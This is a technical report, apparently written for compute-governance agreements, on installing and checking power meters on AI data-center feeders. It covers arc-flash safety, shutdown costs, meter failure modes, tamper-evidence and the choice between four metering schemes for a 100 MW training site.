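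Past accidents support this caution. In 1992, electricians plugged a disconnect box into a 480 V bus duct, restored power, and then began attaching conductors inside the box. OSHA records that a bolt sheared and a piece fell to the bottom. One electrician reached for it and touched a live part, causing an arc that burned two people. A year later, according to OSHA, a wrench caused a similar accident as an electrician removed a disconnect from a bus duct.

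European practice is similar. EN 50110-1 has separate procedures for work on dead parts, on live parts and near live parts. For dead work, electricians disconnect the circuit, secure it against reconnection, verify that it is dead, earth and short-circuit it, and cover any live parts nearby. Britain's Electricity at Work Regulations 1989 allow live work only if it is unreasonable for the conductor to be dead, it is reasonable for someone to work on it live, and the employer takes suitable precautions. The word "unreasonable" seems to leave more room than OSHA's rule for arguing that a shutdown would cost too much. States with different rules would have to agree on which apply to the verifier's work, and the strictest rule in each case would be the safest choice.

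The type letter on a permanent sensor doesn't show whether the sensor is safe to fit live. The letters come from IEC 61010-2-032, the safety standard for hand-held current clamps, which excludes sensors used as fixed equipment. According to BSI, Type A sensors can go on and off bare live conductors, and the parts that the user holds protect against shock. Type B sensors protect against short circuits during fitting but need some additional protection against shock (IEC, 2002). An inspector's portable reference clamp should be Type A. The standard's fifth edition, which replaces the 2019 one, moves the type definitions to an annex.

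### What determines how badly an arc burns

An arc flash is an explosive electrical discharge through air. A dropped tool, a loose wire strand or even dust can start one between two conductors, or between a conductor and the cabinet. The hot gas conducts electricity, so the arc keeps burning after the object that started it has vaporized, until a breaker or fuse cuts the power.

In August 2022, an arc flash burned three workers at Google's data center site in Council Bluffs, Iowa. The local fire chief said they were accessing an electrical cabinet, according to CBS News' *Google data center has electrical explosion, causing injuries*. TechCentral.ie's *Electrical explosion reported at Google's Iowa data centre* (2022) places the accident at a substation near the main building and adds that a helicopter took one of the workers to a hospital in Nebraska. Data Center Frontier's *Incident at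 Google Data Center Highlights Risks of Arc Flash* reports that a 2009 busway fault at Fisher Plaza in Seattle cost $6.8 million.

Engineers describe the danger by the incident energy, the heat that reaches each square centimeter of a worker's skin or clothing, in calories. About 1.2 cal/cm² is enough to cause a second-degree burn. The IEEE's relaying committee, IEEE PSRC, relates the energy to the short-circuit current, the length of the arc, the time the breaker takes to clear it and the worker's distance. As a rough guide,

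incident energy ∝ arcing current × clearing time / distanceˣ

Rafter gives x as 2, which suits an arc in open air. A cabinet directs more of the heat out through its open door, so the energy falls off more slowly with distance. In a sample result for 480 V switchgear in Eaton's *Arc flash mitigation checklist*, the incident energy is 14.9 cal/cm² at 2 feet and falls to the burn threshold at 11 feet 1 inch, which implies that x is about 1.5. Doubling the distance would then divide the exposure by about 2.8 instead of 4.

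Engineers usually calculate arc flash hazards with IEEE 1584, a method fitted to laboratory tests of three-phase arcs. They start with the bolted fault current, which is the current that would flow if the conductors were bolted together. A 2.5 MVA transformer with an impedance of 5.75 percent can supply about 17 times its rated current, or roughly 60,000 A at 415 V. The method then estimates the arcing current, which is lower because the arc resists the flow, from the voltage, the gap between the conductors and their arrangement. In Eaton's example, a bolted fault current of 38,400 A gives an arcing current of 19,300 A.

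The engineer then reads the clearing time from the breaker's trip curve and calculates the energy at the distance where the worker will stand. A second calculation uses a slightly lower arcing current, and the engineer keeps the worse result, because a weaker arc can be more dangerous if the breaker takes longer to trip. For example, a breaker might trip in 3 cycles at 19,000 A but take 30 cycles at 15,000 A, which is below its instant-trip setting. The weaker arc would then deliver nearly eight times the energy.

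Phillips, vice-chair of the IEEE 1584 working group, calculates in *Time Is Everything* how much the clearing time matters on a 480 V system with a bolted fault current of 40,000 A. The last column of the table estimates the distance at which the energy falls to 1.2 cal/cm², using the value of x from Eaton's example.

| Clearing time | Incident energy at 61 cm | Distance to the burn threshold |
|---|---|---|
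| 30 cycles (0.5 s) | 20.74 cal/cm² | About 4 m |
| 3 cycles (0.05 s) | 2.07 cal/cm² | About 0.9 m |
| 4 ms, with a device that quenches the arc | 0.17 cal/cm² | Less than 0.2 m |

A 30-cycle delay can be deliberate. It gives a smaller breaker downstream time to clear a fault in one rack before the larger breaker cuts off a whole section. Many large breakers have a maintenance mode that removes the delay while people are working nearby. *Starting Small* (2020), a paper on arc flash in industrial plants, recommends considering this mode, along with fiber-optic sensors that detect an arc's light, before upgrading the relays. In maintenance mode, a minor fault could shut down the whole feeder, so the operator should turn the mode off when the work ends. The mode is worth using even for a planned shutdown, since the crew may have to open cabinets near live equipment.

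Uptime Institute's *Rising densities pose hidden risks for electricians* (2026) warns that operators are already packing more power into each hall at 415 and 480 V, while many electricians assume that low voltage means low risk. The change to 800 V DC will also bring longer arcs because, as Fierce Network's *Higher voltage, higher risk* explains, direct current lacks the regular drops to zero that help an AC arc go out. IEEE 1584 covers only three-phase AC, so an operator needs a separate calculation for the DC side.

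### Switching off, fitting the sensor and switching on again

Every option begins with the same isolation procedure. The federal regulation sets out the steps, and the electricians must follow them in order:

1. Work out a safe procedure, then disconnect the circuit from every source of power. A push button or control switch isn't enough by itself.
2. Release stored energy, for example by discharging capacitors.
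3. Put a lock and a tag on each disconnecting switch.
4. Try to restart the equipment, then test the conductors for voltage, including voltage that comes back from another source.

Steps 1 and 4 are harder in a data center because a switchboard may have connections to the utility transformer, the generators, the uninterruptible power supply and a neighboring switchboard. Opening the main breaker may therefore leave part of it live. ISHN's *OSHA analyzes two arc flash accidents* describes an electrician who was closing the door of a panel he believed was dead when an arc knocked him unconscious. A voltage test beforehand would have revealed the danger.

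The operator's own electricians, or a contractor acceptable to both sides, should do the electrical work, because the law allows only qualified people near live parts and the operator knows the wiring. The verifier still needs to see the result, so inspectors can examine and photograph the fitted sensors while the cabinet is still dead and open, then seal them before the covers go back on. An inspector who reaches into the cabinet should also have a personal lock on the breaker. Under the US rule, the person who applied a lock normally removes it, so the operator can't restore power while the inspector is still working.

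The hours in the next table are rough estimates for an experienced crew with all the parts on hand. They include about two hours to isolate, test and restore the circuit. A planner should replace them with the contractor's own figures.

| Option | Main work while the power is off | Hours off | What loses power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogowski coils on a 2.5 MW feeder | Fit three coils and the voltage leads | 3–5 | The feeder |
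| Split-core CTs on the same feeder | Fit a CT on each of 30 parallel cables and the voltage leads | 5–9 | The feeder |
| Metered plug-in boxes on a busway | Replace the boxes for eight racks | 6–10 | The row |
| Closed-core CTs on copper bars | Unbolt part of each bar, slide on a CT, reassemble and test the joints | 10–18 | The feeder |
| Full inline meter on a large feeder | Install a metering cabinet with CTs, fuses and terminals | 24–72 | The feeder |

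A flexible coil is the quickest sensor to install because one coil can go around all ten cables of a phase, while the CTs must go around the cables one at a time. The installer closes each sensor with its arrow pointing the right way, fixes it so it can't slide, and routes its leads away from the bars. The voltage leads need fuses close to where they connect, because an unprotected thin wire could explode in a short circuit.

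Even routing the leads in a live cabinet is risky. In September 2023, a 22-year-old electrician in Alabama suffered life-threatening arc-flash burns while guiding wires through electrical equipment, according to the US Department of Labor.

To install metered busway boxes, the electricians switch off the busway and the racks, exchange the boxes and reconnect the cables. Changing all eight boxes in one shutdown avoids repeating the isolation. Boxes with factory-fitted meters shorten the work.

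Closed-core CTs take longer to install because electricians have to dismantle part of the main current path. After reassembly, they tighten each joint to the manufacturer's setting and measure its resistance. At 3,500 A, a joint of 50 millionths of an ohm would dissipate about 610 W as heat at a single point. The electricians also wire the CT outputs to a shorting block and leave them shorted until the meter is in place.

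A full inline meter needs the most preparation. The operator has to find floor space, order the cabinet, and have an engineer recalculate the short-circuit rating and the breaker settings. Preparation may take months, but the chips can keep running while the crew builds and tests the cabinet and installs most of the wiring. On a small circuit whose full current passes through the meter, the shutdown may take only half a day.

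Before the crew restores power, a qualified person checks that nobody has left tools, jumpers or temporary earth connections behind. The crew then warns everyone to stand clear, removes the locks and checks that nobody is near the equipment. According to ISHN, arcs are common when power is restored, which is also when a fault in the new work would appear. In 2003, OSHA recorded the death of an electrician in an arc blast as he tried to restore power after servicing a breaker. Closing the breaker remotely keeps everyone out of range.

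The inspector can check the meter's readings only under a real load, so the operator then restarts the chips and the inspector compares each phase with the operator's meter or a portable reference. It's better to do this before the crew leaves, because one sensor may be reversed even if the voltage leads are correct.

A 2.5 MW feeder powers about 1,000 Rubin GPUs and their share of the cooling. If the GPUs all stop for four hours while electricians fit Rogowski coils, the operator loses 4,000 GPU-hours. If electricians fit closed-core CTs instead and the job takes 16 hours, the loss is 16,000 GPU-hours. At $5 per GPU-hour, the difference is $60,000 per feeder, probably far more than the difference in sensor prices.

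### Switching off one feed while the chips keep running

Many data centers can avoid this loss because they have more than one way to supply each rack. N is the equipment needed to carry the full load. N+1 adds one spare unit, and 2N means two complete sets, usually with two separate paths to the racks.

In a 2N building, each rack has power supplies on path A and path B, and each path normally carries half the load. If the section draws 2.5 MW, each feeder carries about 1,750 A. Electricians can switch off feeder A, fit its meter and switch it back on while B carries the full 3,500 A. They do the same for B on another day. The chips keep running throughout, as long as every rack has working connections to both paths and B can carry the whole load.

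During the work, the section runs on path B alone. If path B fails on average once in five years, the chance that it fails during an eight-hour job is about 1 in 5,500. The real risk is higher, because the extra load may expose a weak joint, and someone may switch off path B by mistake and cut power to the whole section. Before starting, it's sensible to save the training job, check path B's connections with a thermal camera and postpone other maintenance.

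N+1 redundancy does not always let an operator install a meter without a shutdown. Suppose three 1.25 MW battery units support a 2.5 MW load. The operator can isolate any one of them for maintenance, but if all three feed the same output bar, installing a sensor on that bar still requires a complete shutdown. The planner should therefore check whether power can reach the racks without passing through the conductor where the sensor will go.

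A building is concurrently maintainable if the operator can switch off any part of its power system for planned work without stopping the computers. Rafter says Tiers III and IV of the Uptime Institute's classification require this. The operator of a site with a genuine Tier III or IV certificate would find it very hard to justify fitting a sensor to a live circuit, because the design already provides a way to shut the circuit off.

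This flexibility also means the verifier has to meter both paths, which doubles the number of sensors. While only A has a meter, the operator can move load onto B, where it goes unmeasured. The bypass cables that carry power around a battery unit during maintenance need meters for the same reason. Until every path has a meter, the verifier could put temporary clamp-on sensors on the remaining paths or treat the record as incomplete.

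Some AI sites have less backup than an ordinary data center. In November 2025, Microsoft said that its Fairwater site in Atlanta could do without on-site generators, uninterruptible power supplies and dual power cords for its GPUs because the local grid was reliable enough. Switching off a feeder at a site like this means switching off the chips it supplies, but there are also fewer sources to isolate and fewer paths to meter.

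Training can tolerate planned shutdowns better than a bank or hospital system can. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3, or almost nine a day, and 47 of them were planned. A planned shutdown is most disruptive when one job spans the whole site, because switching off a single feeder can stop every chip. An operator with forty feeders wouldn't want to stop the whole site once for each feeder. It could restart the job on 39 feeders and take turns switching off one at a time, which would reduce capacity by 2.5 percent, or use several crews to do all the work in a few long shutdowns.

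### Fitting meters during construction or maintenance

An inline meter is cheapest to install before the circuit first carries power. The switchboard manufacturer can fit closed-core CTs and voltage terminals in the factory, where the verifier can watch the accuracy tests. No chips have to stop, so installing an inline meter causes almost no more disruption than installing a clamp-on one. The agreement has to specify the meter before the operator orders the switchboards, because a later change could delay the building.

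During construction, electricians may be wiring one row while engineers test the next one under power. Occupational Health & Safety's *Safe Handoffs* (2026) advises safety leaders at data centers to check workers' qualifications and decide who will tell the crews about each change. The verifier's inspectors should be told too, because a cabinet that was dead in the morning may be live by the afternoon.

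At an existing site, the operator sometimes has to switch off each switchboard to clean it, test its breakers and tighten its connections, often every one to five years depending on the equipment and its condition. Adding CTs during that shutdown saves the time a separate isolation and testing would take, although it may extend the work. If the interval is three years and the agreement begins at a random point in the cycle, the average wait for the next shutdown would be eighteen months.

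The verifier could fit clamp-on sensors in the meantime, then replace them or calibrate them against a reference during the planned shutdown. Operators also rebuild halls for new generations of chips, and the first rows with 800 V power will need new electrical rooms anyway. An agreement could require inline meters in any new or rebuilt section while accepting clamp-on sensors elsewhere for a fixed period. Without a deadline, an operator who didn't want meters could keep postponing the shutdown.

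A site that won't have a meter for years can still prepare for one. During any shutdown, electricians could bring fused voltage leads out to terminals on the front of the cabinet and leave space around the conductors for a sensor. A later crew would still have to switch off the circuit to fit the sensor, but would have less to do while it was off. That crew could also bring the sensor's low-voltage output to the front, so that an inspector could replace the meter without opening the main cabinet.

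Nuclear inspectors have used a similar approach to avoid interrupting a facility. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has monitored the power of research reactors by measuring the flow and temperature of the cooling water. The calculation is

heat output = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

If 600 kg of water passes through a reactor each second and warms by 10 °C, the reactor is producing about 25 MW of heat. Ultrasonic flow sensors can be strapped to the outside of the pipe, so nobody has to cut into it.

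Measuring a reactor's heat serves a purpose similar to compute accounting. A reactor that uses natural uranium makes a little under a gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat, so running at 25 MW for a year could produce about 8 kg, the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a nuclear weapon. An inspector who knows the total heat can estimate the most plutonium the operator could have made. The estimate depends on the fuel and how long it stayed in the reactor, much as the number of operations depends on how the chips used their energy.

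The comparison with reactors is less reassuring about installation. A technician can strap a flow sensor to a low-pressure water pipe while the reactor runs, with radiation as the main concern, but a clamp-on current sensor usually has to go inside a switchboard. The IAEA encourages "safeguards by design", in which the builders of a nuclear facility talk to inspectors about their instruments before construction. That may be the more useful precedent for data centers, where it would mean putting the CTs on the switchboard drawings.

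## What can fail after installation and how it shows

After the crew restores power, a new meter can fail by cutting the supply to the chips or by reporting wrong readings. The operator notices a cut within a second, but a wrong reading can stay in the record for months, and the verifier may mistake it for evidence of honest behavior or of cheating.

### Parts that carry the load current

An inline meter adds parts to the path that feeds the chips, whereas a clamp-on sensor adds none. If a circuit has no other path, the failure of any one of these parts cuts the power. A small meter that carries the full current adds a terminal or socket contact on each side of each phase, six in all on a three-phase circuit, plus the conductors inside it. A shunt for direct current adds two bolted joints. On a 3,500 A feeder, the closed-core CTs carry none of the load current, but the metering cabinet usually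 has removable copper links that let electricians slide the CTs on, with a bolted joint at each end of each link.

A bolted joint looks solid, but it conducts only through microscopic spots where the two surfaces touch. Slade (2018), in *Reliability and Maintenance of Bolted Busbar Connections*, gives the resistance of those spots as

R = (ρ / 2) × √(πH / F)

where ρ is the metal's resistivity, H is its hardness and F is the force of the bolts. The area of the overlap doesn't appear in the formula, so a wide joint can still be a bad one if the bolts are loose. Slade considers a joint to be in the first stage of failure once its resistance reaches 1.5 times the original value. By this formula, that happens when the bolts have lost a little over half their force.

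Vibration reduces the clamping force of bolts, and so do heating and cooling, because steel bolts and copper or aluminum bars expand by different amounts. Cone-shaped spring washers help maintain the pressure. Corrosive gas can also enter the joint and shrink the contact spots, faster when the joint is hot. A good joint may therefore stay stable for many years and then fail quickly.

The contact spots can be much hotter than the bar around them. Their temperature T, in kelvin, is approximately

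T² = T₀² + U² / 4L

where T₀ is the temperature of the bar, U is the voltage across the joint, and L is a constant of about 2.45 × 10⁻⁸ for most metals. A sound joint of 3 microohms drops about 10 millivolts at 3,500 A, so on a bar at 60 °C its spots are less than 2 °C hotter than the bar. The 50-microohm joint from the installation example drops 175 millivolts, which puts its spots at roughly 380 °C. Copper softens at about 190 °C.

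A thermal camera measures only surface temperature and tends to find the problem late. When the 3-microohm joint reaches 4.5 microohms, it gives off 55 W instead of 37 W, and a heavy copper bar carries away the extra heat. Slade adds that the camera is unreliable on shiny metal and useless on joints under tape or insulating covers. Measuring the joint's resistance finds the fault earlier, but electricians normally do this with the circuit dead, and they need a reading from the day of installation for comparison.

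Spinsante, Iadarola and colleagues (*Temperature Rise in MV Switchgears*, 2022) loosened six bolts in a 12,000 V cabinet to less than a tenth of the specified torque and ran 630 A through it for eight hours. The loose joints ran at most 3.7 °C hotter than they had when tight. In the worst phase, the resistance from one end of the cabinet to the other rose by 26 microohms, which adds only 10 W of heat at 630 A but would add about 320 W on a large feeder carrying 3,500 A.

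Heat at a joint rises with the square of the current. The Snell Group's *Classification of Electrical Problems Detected by Infrared Thermography* (2021) notes that a bad connection at 80 percent of a circuit's rating gives off 16 times as much heat as at 20 percent. Inspectors should therefore ask for thermal scans at high load. In a building with two supply paths, if one path fails, the current in the other doubles, so a weak joint there gives off four times the heat.

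The feeder's breaker doesn't react to a loose joint at first, because the joint draws no extra current. The 610 W lost in the joint doesn't stand out on the meter either, since it is only 0.02 percent of a 2.5 MW load. The breaker trips once the heat has ruined the insulation or melted something across two phases, and by then there may be an arc. Some smaller breakers sense heat directly and may trip earlier if the hot joint is right beside them. Zhou and Schoepf tested busbar joints at up to 5,000 A and describe overheated joints as frequent precursors of fires and arc flash (*Characteristics of Overheated Electrical Joints Due to Loose Connection*).

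If a joint fails upstream of the uninterruptible power supply, the batteries power the chips while the operator brings in another source. If it fails downstream, the chips stop at once. The verifier gets the best measurement downstream, where the batteries can't smooth out the regular power swings of training, but an inline meter is also riskiest there.

### How clamp-on equipment can still cut the power

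A clamp-on sensor makes no electrical connection to the main conductors, but the meter's voltage leads do. If the insulation on a lead wears through against the edge of a cabinet, the lead shorts a phase to earth. A fuse close to the busbar clears the fault, and the meter loses one voltage input while the feeder stays energized. Only the feeder's breaker can clear a fault between the busbar and the fuse, so that stretch of wire should be very short and well insulated. Inline meters on large feeders need the same leads, so they carry the same risk.

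A sensor can also come loose. A large split-core CT contains a lot of steel and can start an arc if it falls across two bare bars. The straps that hold a sensor have to survive years of heat. SEL rates its flexible CT for use at up to 85 °C, and cheap plastic ties may not last at that temperature. Thirty CTs on the parallel cables of one feeder might also block the air that cools the cabinet. The planner should ask the switchboard's manufacturer about this before installation and scan the cabinet at full load afterwards.

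The least obvious risk comes from sharing a CT with a protection relay, which signals a breaker to open. If the verifier's meter adds too much resistance to the CT's output circuit, the CT may saturate during a short circuit and the relay may respond late. If an electrician leaves the CT's output shorted after a meter change, no current reaches the relay. Some relays compare the current entering a piece of equipment with the current leaving it, so a missing signal registers as a fault and the breaker opens unnecessarily. The safest way to share a CT is to clamp a small sensor around its output wire, which adds almost no resistance. Whichever method is used, the engineer responsible for the protection settings should approve the change, and someone should test the relay before the crew leaves.

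### What the outage statistics cover

No public dataset seems to isolate outages caused by metering equipment. The best general source is the Uptime Institute's yearly report, *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026), which found that half of 754 operators had suffered an impactful outage in the past three years. Power problems caused 45 percent of the most recent ones, down from 54 percent a year earlier, although only 96 operators answered that question. The most common sources of these power problems were uninterruptible power supplies, followed by transfer switches and generators. Meters are not among the main causes listed, but an operator who lost a feeder to a bad joint in a metering cabinet would probably have reported it as a distribution fault.

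Of 220 survey respondents, 92 percent said human error had contributed at least a little to their outages. The most common form was staff not following procedures, and respondents also cited installation mistakes. One of the big outages of 2025 began with a procedural error during cooling system maintenance and disrupted financial markets for 11 hours. Opening a cabinet to check a meter carries the same kind of risk, which is a reason to prefer checks that can be done with the doors closed.

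Donnellan and colleagues do not yet focus on AI sites and say that the causes of failures there are poorly understood. Some large training sites were built quickly with relatively little backup, though the recent trend is toward more. They also describe a worldwide shortage of transformers and switchgear, so an operator whose switchboard burns out may wait a long time for a replacement.

### A reliability estimate for forty feeders

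Inline meters add to the risk by adding bolted joints. As a rough estimate, if a 100 MW site has forty 2.5 MW feeders and each metering cabinet adds one copper link per phase, bolted at both ends, the site gains six joints per feeder, or 240 in total.

The failure rate is an assumption, borrowed from the US Department of the Army's *Survey of Reliability and Availability Information for Power Distribution* (2006). It lists eight failures of low-voltage cable connections in about 21,600 unit-years, or 0.00037 a year for each. The data date from the early 1990s, and more than half of the sites were power plants or hospitals. The category also covers underground cables, not busbar links. With only eight failures, the true rate could easily be half or double. If every joint failure cuts off its feeder, the expected number of interruptions is

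40 feeders × 6 joints × 0.00037 = 0.089 a year

or one in about eleven years.

A site with two supply paths needs twice as many meters and has twice as many joint failures, but a section loses power only if the other path fails to take over. As with planned work on one path, the other is unlikely to break down at the same time, and the greater risk is that the changeover goes wrong. The figures in the table are based on an assumed changeover failure rate of one in twenty.

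| | One supply path | Two supply paths |
|---|---|---|
| Metered feeders | 40 | 80 |
| Added joints | 240 | 480 |
| A joint fails | Once in 11 years | Once in 5.6 years |
| A 2.5 MW section loses power | Once in 11 years | Once in about 110 years |

Existing equipment fails more often than the new joints. The Department of the Army gives a failure rate of 0.0095 a year for low-voltage switchgear, so forty switchboards would have a failure about every two and a half years, though not all of these would cut the power. The new joints add roughly a quarter to that rate. For a training site, the interruptions themselves are trivial because a large run can already stop several times a day for other reasons.

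Most of the expected loss from joint failures comes from the rare, severe ones. If every joint failure stopped 1,000 Rubin GPUs for 12 hours, the expected loss at $5 per GPU-hour would be about $5,000 a year for the whole site. If one failure in ten destroyed a switchboard and idled those GPUs for three months, those failures would add nearly $100,000 a year. Both figures assume ordinary workmanship. If a crew left one joint in a hundred loose, the site would have two or three loose joints, which would probably pose more risk than all the others combined.

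### When power flows but the reading is wrong

Most wrong readings are recognizable, especially if the meter records each phase separately. The table assumes a balanced three-phase load with a power factor of 0.99.

| Fault | What the record shows | Check that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt or a gap in a split core | One phase reads low, from under 1 percent to tens of percent | Compare the phases with their values on the first day |
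| Rogowski coil out of place | One phase steps up or down by a percent or two and stays there | Fit a second sensor |
| One sensor backwards | That phase is negative; the total is a third of the true power | Read each phase under load |
| Two sensors on each other's phases | Both phases are negative; the total is near zero | Read each phase under load |
| One sensor backwards and on the wrong phase | That phase is positive, but its power factor is about 0.4 or 0.6 | Read each phase's power factor |
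| Lost voltage lead | One phase shows normal current and no power; the total is two thirds | Record voltage and set an alarm |
| Wrong CT ratio in the settings | Every phase is off by the same factor | Apply a known load |
| Drift | The ratio to another meter creeps over months | Compare with a reference every year |

The odd power factors come from the angles between the phases. The three voltages are 120° apart, and at a power factor of 0.99 the current lags its own voltage by 8°. If a sensor is on the wrong phase, the meter pairs its current with a voltage about 112° or 128° away and reports the cosine of that angle, −0.37 or −0.62, as the power factor. If the sensor is also backwards, the value turns positive. This double mistake is the one to watch for because the reading looks plausible. Tesla's *Power Factor (PF) Not Close to 1*, a guide for installers of home meters, treats a power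 factor near 0.5 as a possible sign that a CT is on a different phase from its voltage.

These checks work only when the chips are running. Continental Control Systems' *WattNode for LonWorks* (2016) warns that the filters in idle equipment can show up as a small positive or negative load. The company's meters let a technician correct a backwards sensor in the settings, without a shutdown. The verifier should record any such change, since an undocumented one would later look like interference.

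Faults in the sensor itself are harder to spot than wiring mistakes. A split core can gradually open, so Continental Control Systems suggests holding it closed with a nylon cable tie. A Rogowski coil can slip out of position. Mingotti and colleagues found that coils from different makers respond differently to position, so nobody can predict whether the reading will rise or fall.

Comparing the sum of the feeder readings with the meter at the grid connection can reveal a faulty meter or an undeclared branch. The sum must include the cooling plant. At a 100 MW site with decent sensors, it is uncertain by about 300 kW, before allowing for losses and the grid meter's own error. A backwards sensor on one feeder lowers the sum by 1.67 MW and a lost voltage lead lowers it by 830 kW, so both should stand out. A coil that slips and reads 2 percent low on one phase lowers it by only 17 kW, which is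 too small to detect this way.

Tracking the difference over time helps because losses and fixed biases stay much the same from month to month. The verifier can also use planned work to check a feeder meter. If the operator switches off one feeder while the rest of the site holds steady, the intake meter and the feeder meter should fall by the same amount. A feeder meter that drops by 2.45 MW when the intake drops by 2.50 MW is probably reading 2 percent low. A training run makes the intake fluctuate by far more than this 0.05 MW difference, so the test needs a pause in training or many repetitions.

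Operators often test new halls with load banks, which are large electric heaters, and can use them to check a feeder meter. If the load bank's own calibrated meter shows 500 kW and the feeder meter's reading rises by 485 kW, the feeder meter reads 3 percent low. This test will not reveal a sensor's phase error because the load bank has a power factor of 1, but that error matters little for servers.

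The most direct way to check a sensor is to fit a second one on the same conductor. Adding it later usually means another shutdown, so it makes sense to install both during the first one, ideally a split-core CT and a Rogowski coil, which rarely go wrong in the same way. If they disagree, the operator's own meter can help show which one has changed. Each phase of the feeder needs a second lead and a second meter input, which cost little compared with stopping 1,000 GPUs.

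Comparing records helps distinguish a sensor fault from a real change in load. If a section of the site starts drawing less power, readings on the upstream meters also fall, and so does the heat reaching the cooling plant. If only one record changes, the most likely cause is a sensor fault.

### When the meter stops recording

A meter that stops working for one day can let an operator hide more computation than one that reads 3 percent wrong all month. In the earlier example of 10,000 chips, replacing a meter accurate to 0.2 percent with one accurate to 3 percent allowed about 7 × 10²³ more hidden operations in a month. The same chips could do that many in 20 hours at full speed.

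The Department of the Army records five failures of electric meters in 13,700 unit-years, so forty such meters would have about one failure among them every 70 years. Modern meters with processors and network links probably stop reporting more often. A battery and local memory prevent a network fault from leaving a gap in the data, and a second sensor with its own recorder covers most other gaps.

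The agreement should also say how to count a gap in the meter's readings. One option is to set a small allowance for accidental breakdowns and, beyond that, treat the unmeasured chips as if they had run undeclared work at full speed. The operator would then want to get the meter back in service quickly.

### Seals, housings and signs of interference

Interference by the operator may look much like an ordinary fault. Its signs include a step in one record that no other meter shows, a gap that coincides with heavy use, a changed setting with no entry in the log, and a broken seal. A pattern across many meters is stronger evidence than any single event. If high and low errors were equally likely, nine or more of ten independent sensors would read low at recalibration only about 1 percent of the time. Such a result still wouldn't prove interference, because gaps in split cores always make them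 read low and a bad batch can share one error. The sensible first response is to repair the meter, compare it with a reference and ask questions.

Seals show whether someone has opened something. Nuclear inspectors use numbered metal seals and loops of optical fiber for this. On a metering installation, the sensor, its wiring, the voltage fuses and the meter's case all need seals. If possible, a seal on an outer door should protect all the others, so that an inspector can check it without opening a live cabinet.

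The operator's electricians must be free to break a seal in an emergency. The agreement can require them to photograph the cabinet, report the break within a day and leave the parts in place for the inspector. Putting the measuring terminals in a separate compartment from the load-carrying joints also helps, because if a seal covers both, the operator can't tighten a hot joint without calling an inspector and may put off the work.

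A tamper-evident housing and a secret key that signs each reading can protect the meter's data. If someone opens the case, the meter erases the key, and later readings lack a valid signature. Scher and Thiergart describe a harsher version for AI chips, an enclosure that destroys the chip when it detects tampering. They assume that the cheater is a well-resourced state, which is a good reason not to rely on a single seal or key. They also suggest that inspectors install security cameras to make sure declared chips stay in the building. A camera on the door of each metering cabinet would be a small addition, provided it can't see anything the operator wants to keep private.

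A sensitive tamper-detecting housing can also raise a false alarm when a technician drops the meter or a battery runs down. Every false alarm leaves a gap in the monitoring record, so inspectors should keep calibrated spares on site under seal.

### Recalibration and further shutdowns

Electricians can do much of the maintenance while the chips run, if the original installation allowed for it. A shorting block for the CTs and fused disconnects for the voltage leads let them remove a CT-fed meter without switching off the feeder. The table is for a site that has both.

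| Task | Does the feeder have to be off? |
|---|---|
| Check outer seals, logs and settings | No |
| Thermal scan through a viewing window | No; the load should be high |
| Replace a CT-fed meter with a calibrated spare | No, but an electrician must short the CTs first |
| Compare a sensor with a portable clamp | Sometimes not, if the rules for live testing allow it |
| Clean or reseat a split core, or center a Rogowski coil | Usually yes |
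| Replace a closed-core CT | Yes |
| Replace a meter that carries the full current | Yes, unless its socket has a bypass |
| Measure the resistance of bolted joints | Yes |

A clamp-on sensor is more likely than an inline installation to need someone back inside the cabinet. The inline installation's closed core has no joint to open, so it seldom needs attention, and the meter that reads it is easy to swap. But the inline installation also has load-carrying joints that need testing with the power off. In surveys that Slade cites, the usual maintenance interval for power plant buses was 3 to 12 years, with an average of about 7. The verifier can do its own dead-circuit work during these maintenance shutdowns.

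The verifier can rotate the meters between shutdowns. If inspectors replace four of the forty each year, chosen at random from those not yet tested, and test the removed ones in a laboratory that both sides accept, they could test every meter within about a decade. But the operator would then know that a recently tested meter was safe from another check, so a few of each year's picks should come from the whole set. The laboratory test doesn't cover the sensor, which needs its own comparison on the feeder.

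## Choosing a metering scheme: a worked example for a 100 MW training site

The example site takes 100 MW through one 138,000 V connection, where the utility already has a billing meter. The site has forty sections of 2.5 MW, each with a 415 V feeder and about 1,000 Rubin GPUs with their cooling. Twenty sections also have a second feeder that can carry the section's whole load, so covering every path takes 60 sets of sensors instead of 40. The operator could train large models here but has declared only inference.

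Some real designs have more backup than this. One that Siemens (2026) developed with NVIDIA and the battery company Fluence targets Tier III and is sized for 100 MW of computers and 136 MW in total.

### The four schemes

- Scheme A uses only the output of the existing billing meter.
- Scheme B puts split-core CTs accurate to ±0.75 percent on every feeder.
- Scheme C puts closed-core CTs and revenue-grade meters on every feeder.
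- Scheme D takes the energy total from the billing meter and puts fast meters with Rogowski coils on every feeder.

We assume that each feeder is shut down for 7 hours in scheme B, 14 in C and 4 in D, the midpoints of the earlier estimates. We also assume that two electricians work at the open cabinet throughout and that a GPU-hour is worth $5. The feeder errors come from the earlier error budget, which allows 0.3 percent for voltage.

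For the billing meter, the example uses the rules of Belgium's grid operator, Elia. On circuits of 10 MVA (about 10 MW) or more, Elia (2025) requires a class 0.2 voltage transformer and a class 0.2S CT and meter. Combined in quadrature, those errors come to 0.35 percent. Elia can also allow class 0.5 and 0.5S transformers that went into service before December 2023, which would raise the combined error to 0.73 percent.

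| | A: billing meter | B: split-core CTs | C: closed-core CTs | D: billing meter and coils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error for one feeder | No reading | 0.84% | 0.47% | 1.46% |
| Error in the site total, if feeder errors are independent | 0.35% | 0.13% | 0.07% | 0.35% |
| Error in the site total, if every feeder has the same error | 0.35% | 0.84% | 0.47% | 0.35% |
| Feeder shutdowns | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
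| GPU-hours lost | 0 | 140,000 | 280,000 | 80,000 |
| Value of those hours | $0 | $0.7 million | $1.4 million | $0.4 million |
| People-hours at open cabinets | Almost none | 840 | 1,680 | 480 |
| Load-carrying joints taken apart and remade | 0 | 0 | 360 | 0 |
| Can it reveal undeclared chips? | Only a large surplus across the site | A large surplus in any section | The same as B | The same as B, plus branches that bypass the feeders |
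| Can it tell training from inference? | No | Yes, if the meters report fast enough | The same as B | Yes |
| Can it bound the amount of computation? | Not by itself | Only with re-execution | Only with re-execution | Only with re-execution |

Only the twenty sections with a single feeder lose GPU-hours, since the others run on one feeder while electricians work on the other. Crews spend most of their hours on dead circuits, but the most dangerous moments come when they test for voltage and when they restore power. Schemes B, C and D each involve 60 voltage tests and 60 power restorations, so the shorter jobs probably reduce the risk by less than they reduce the hours.

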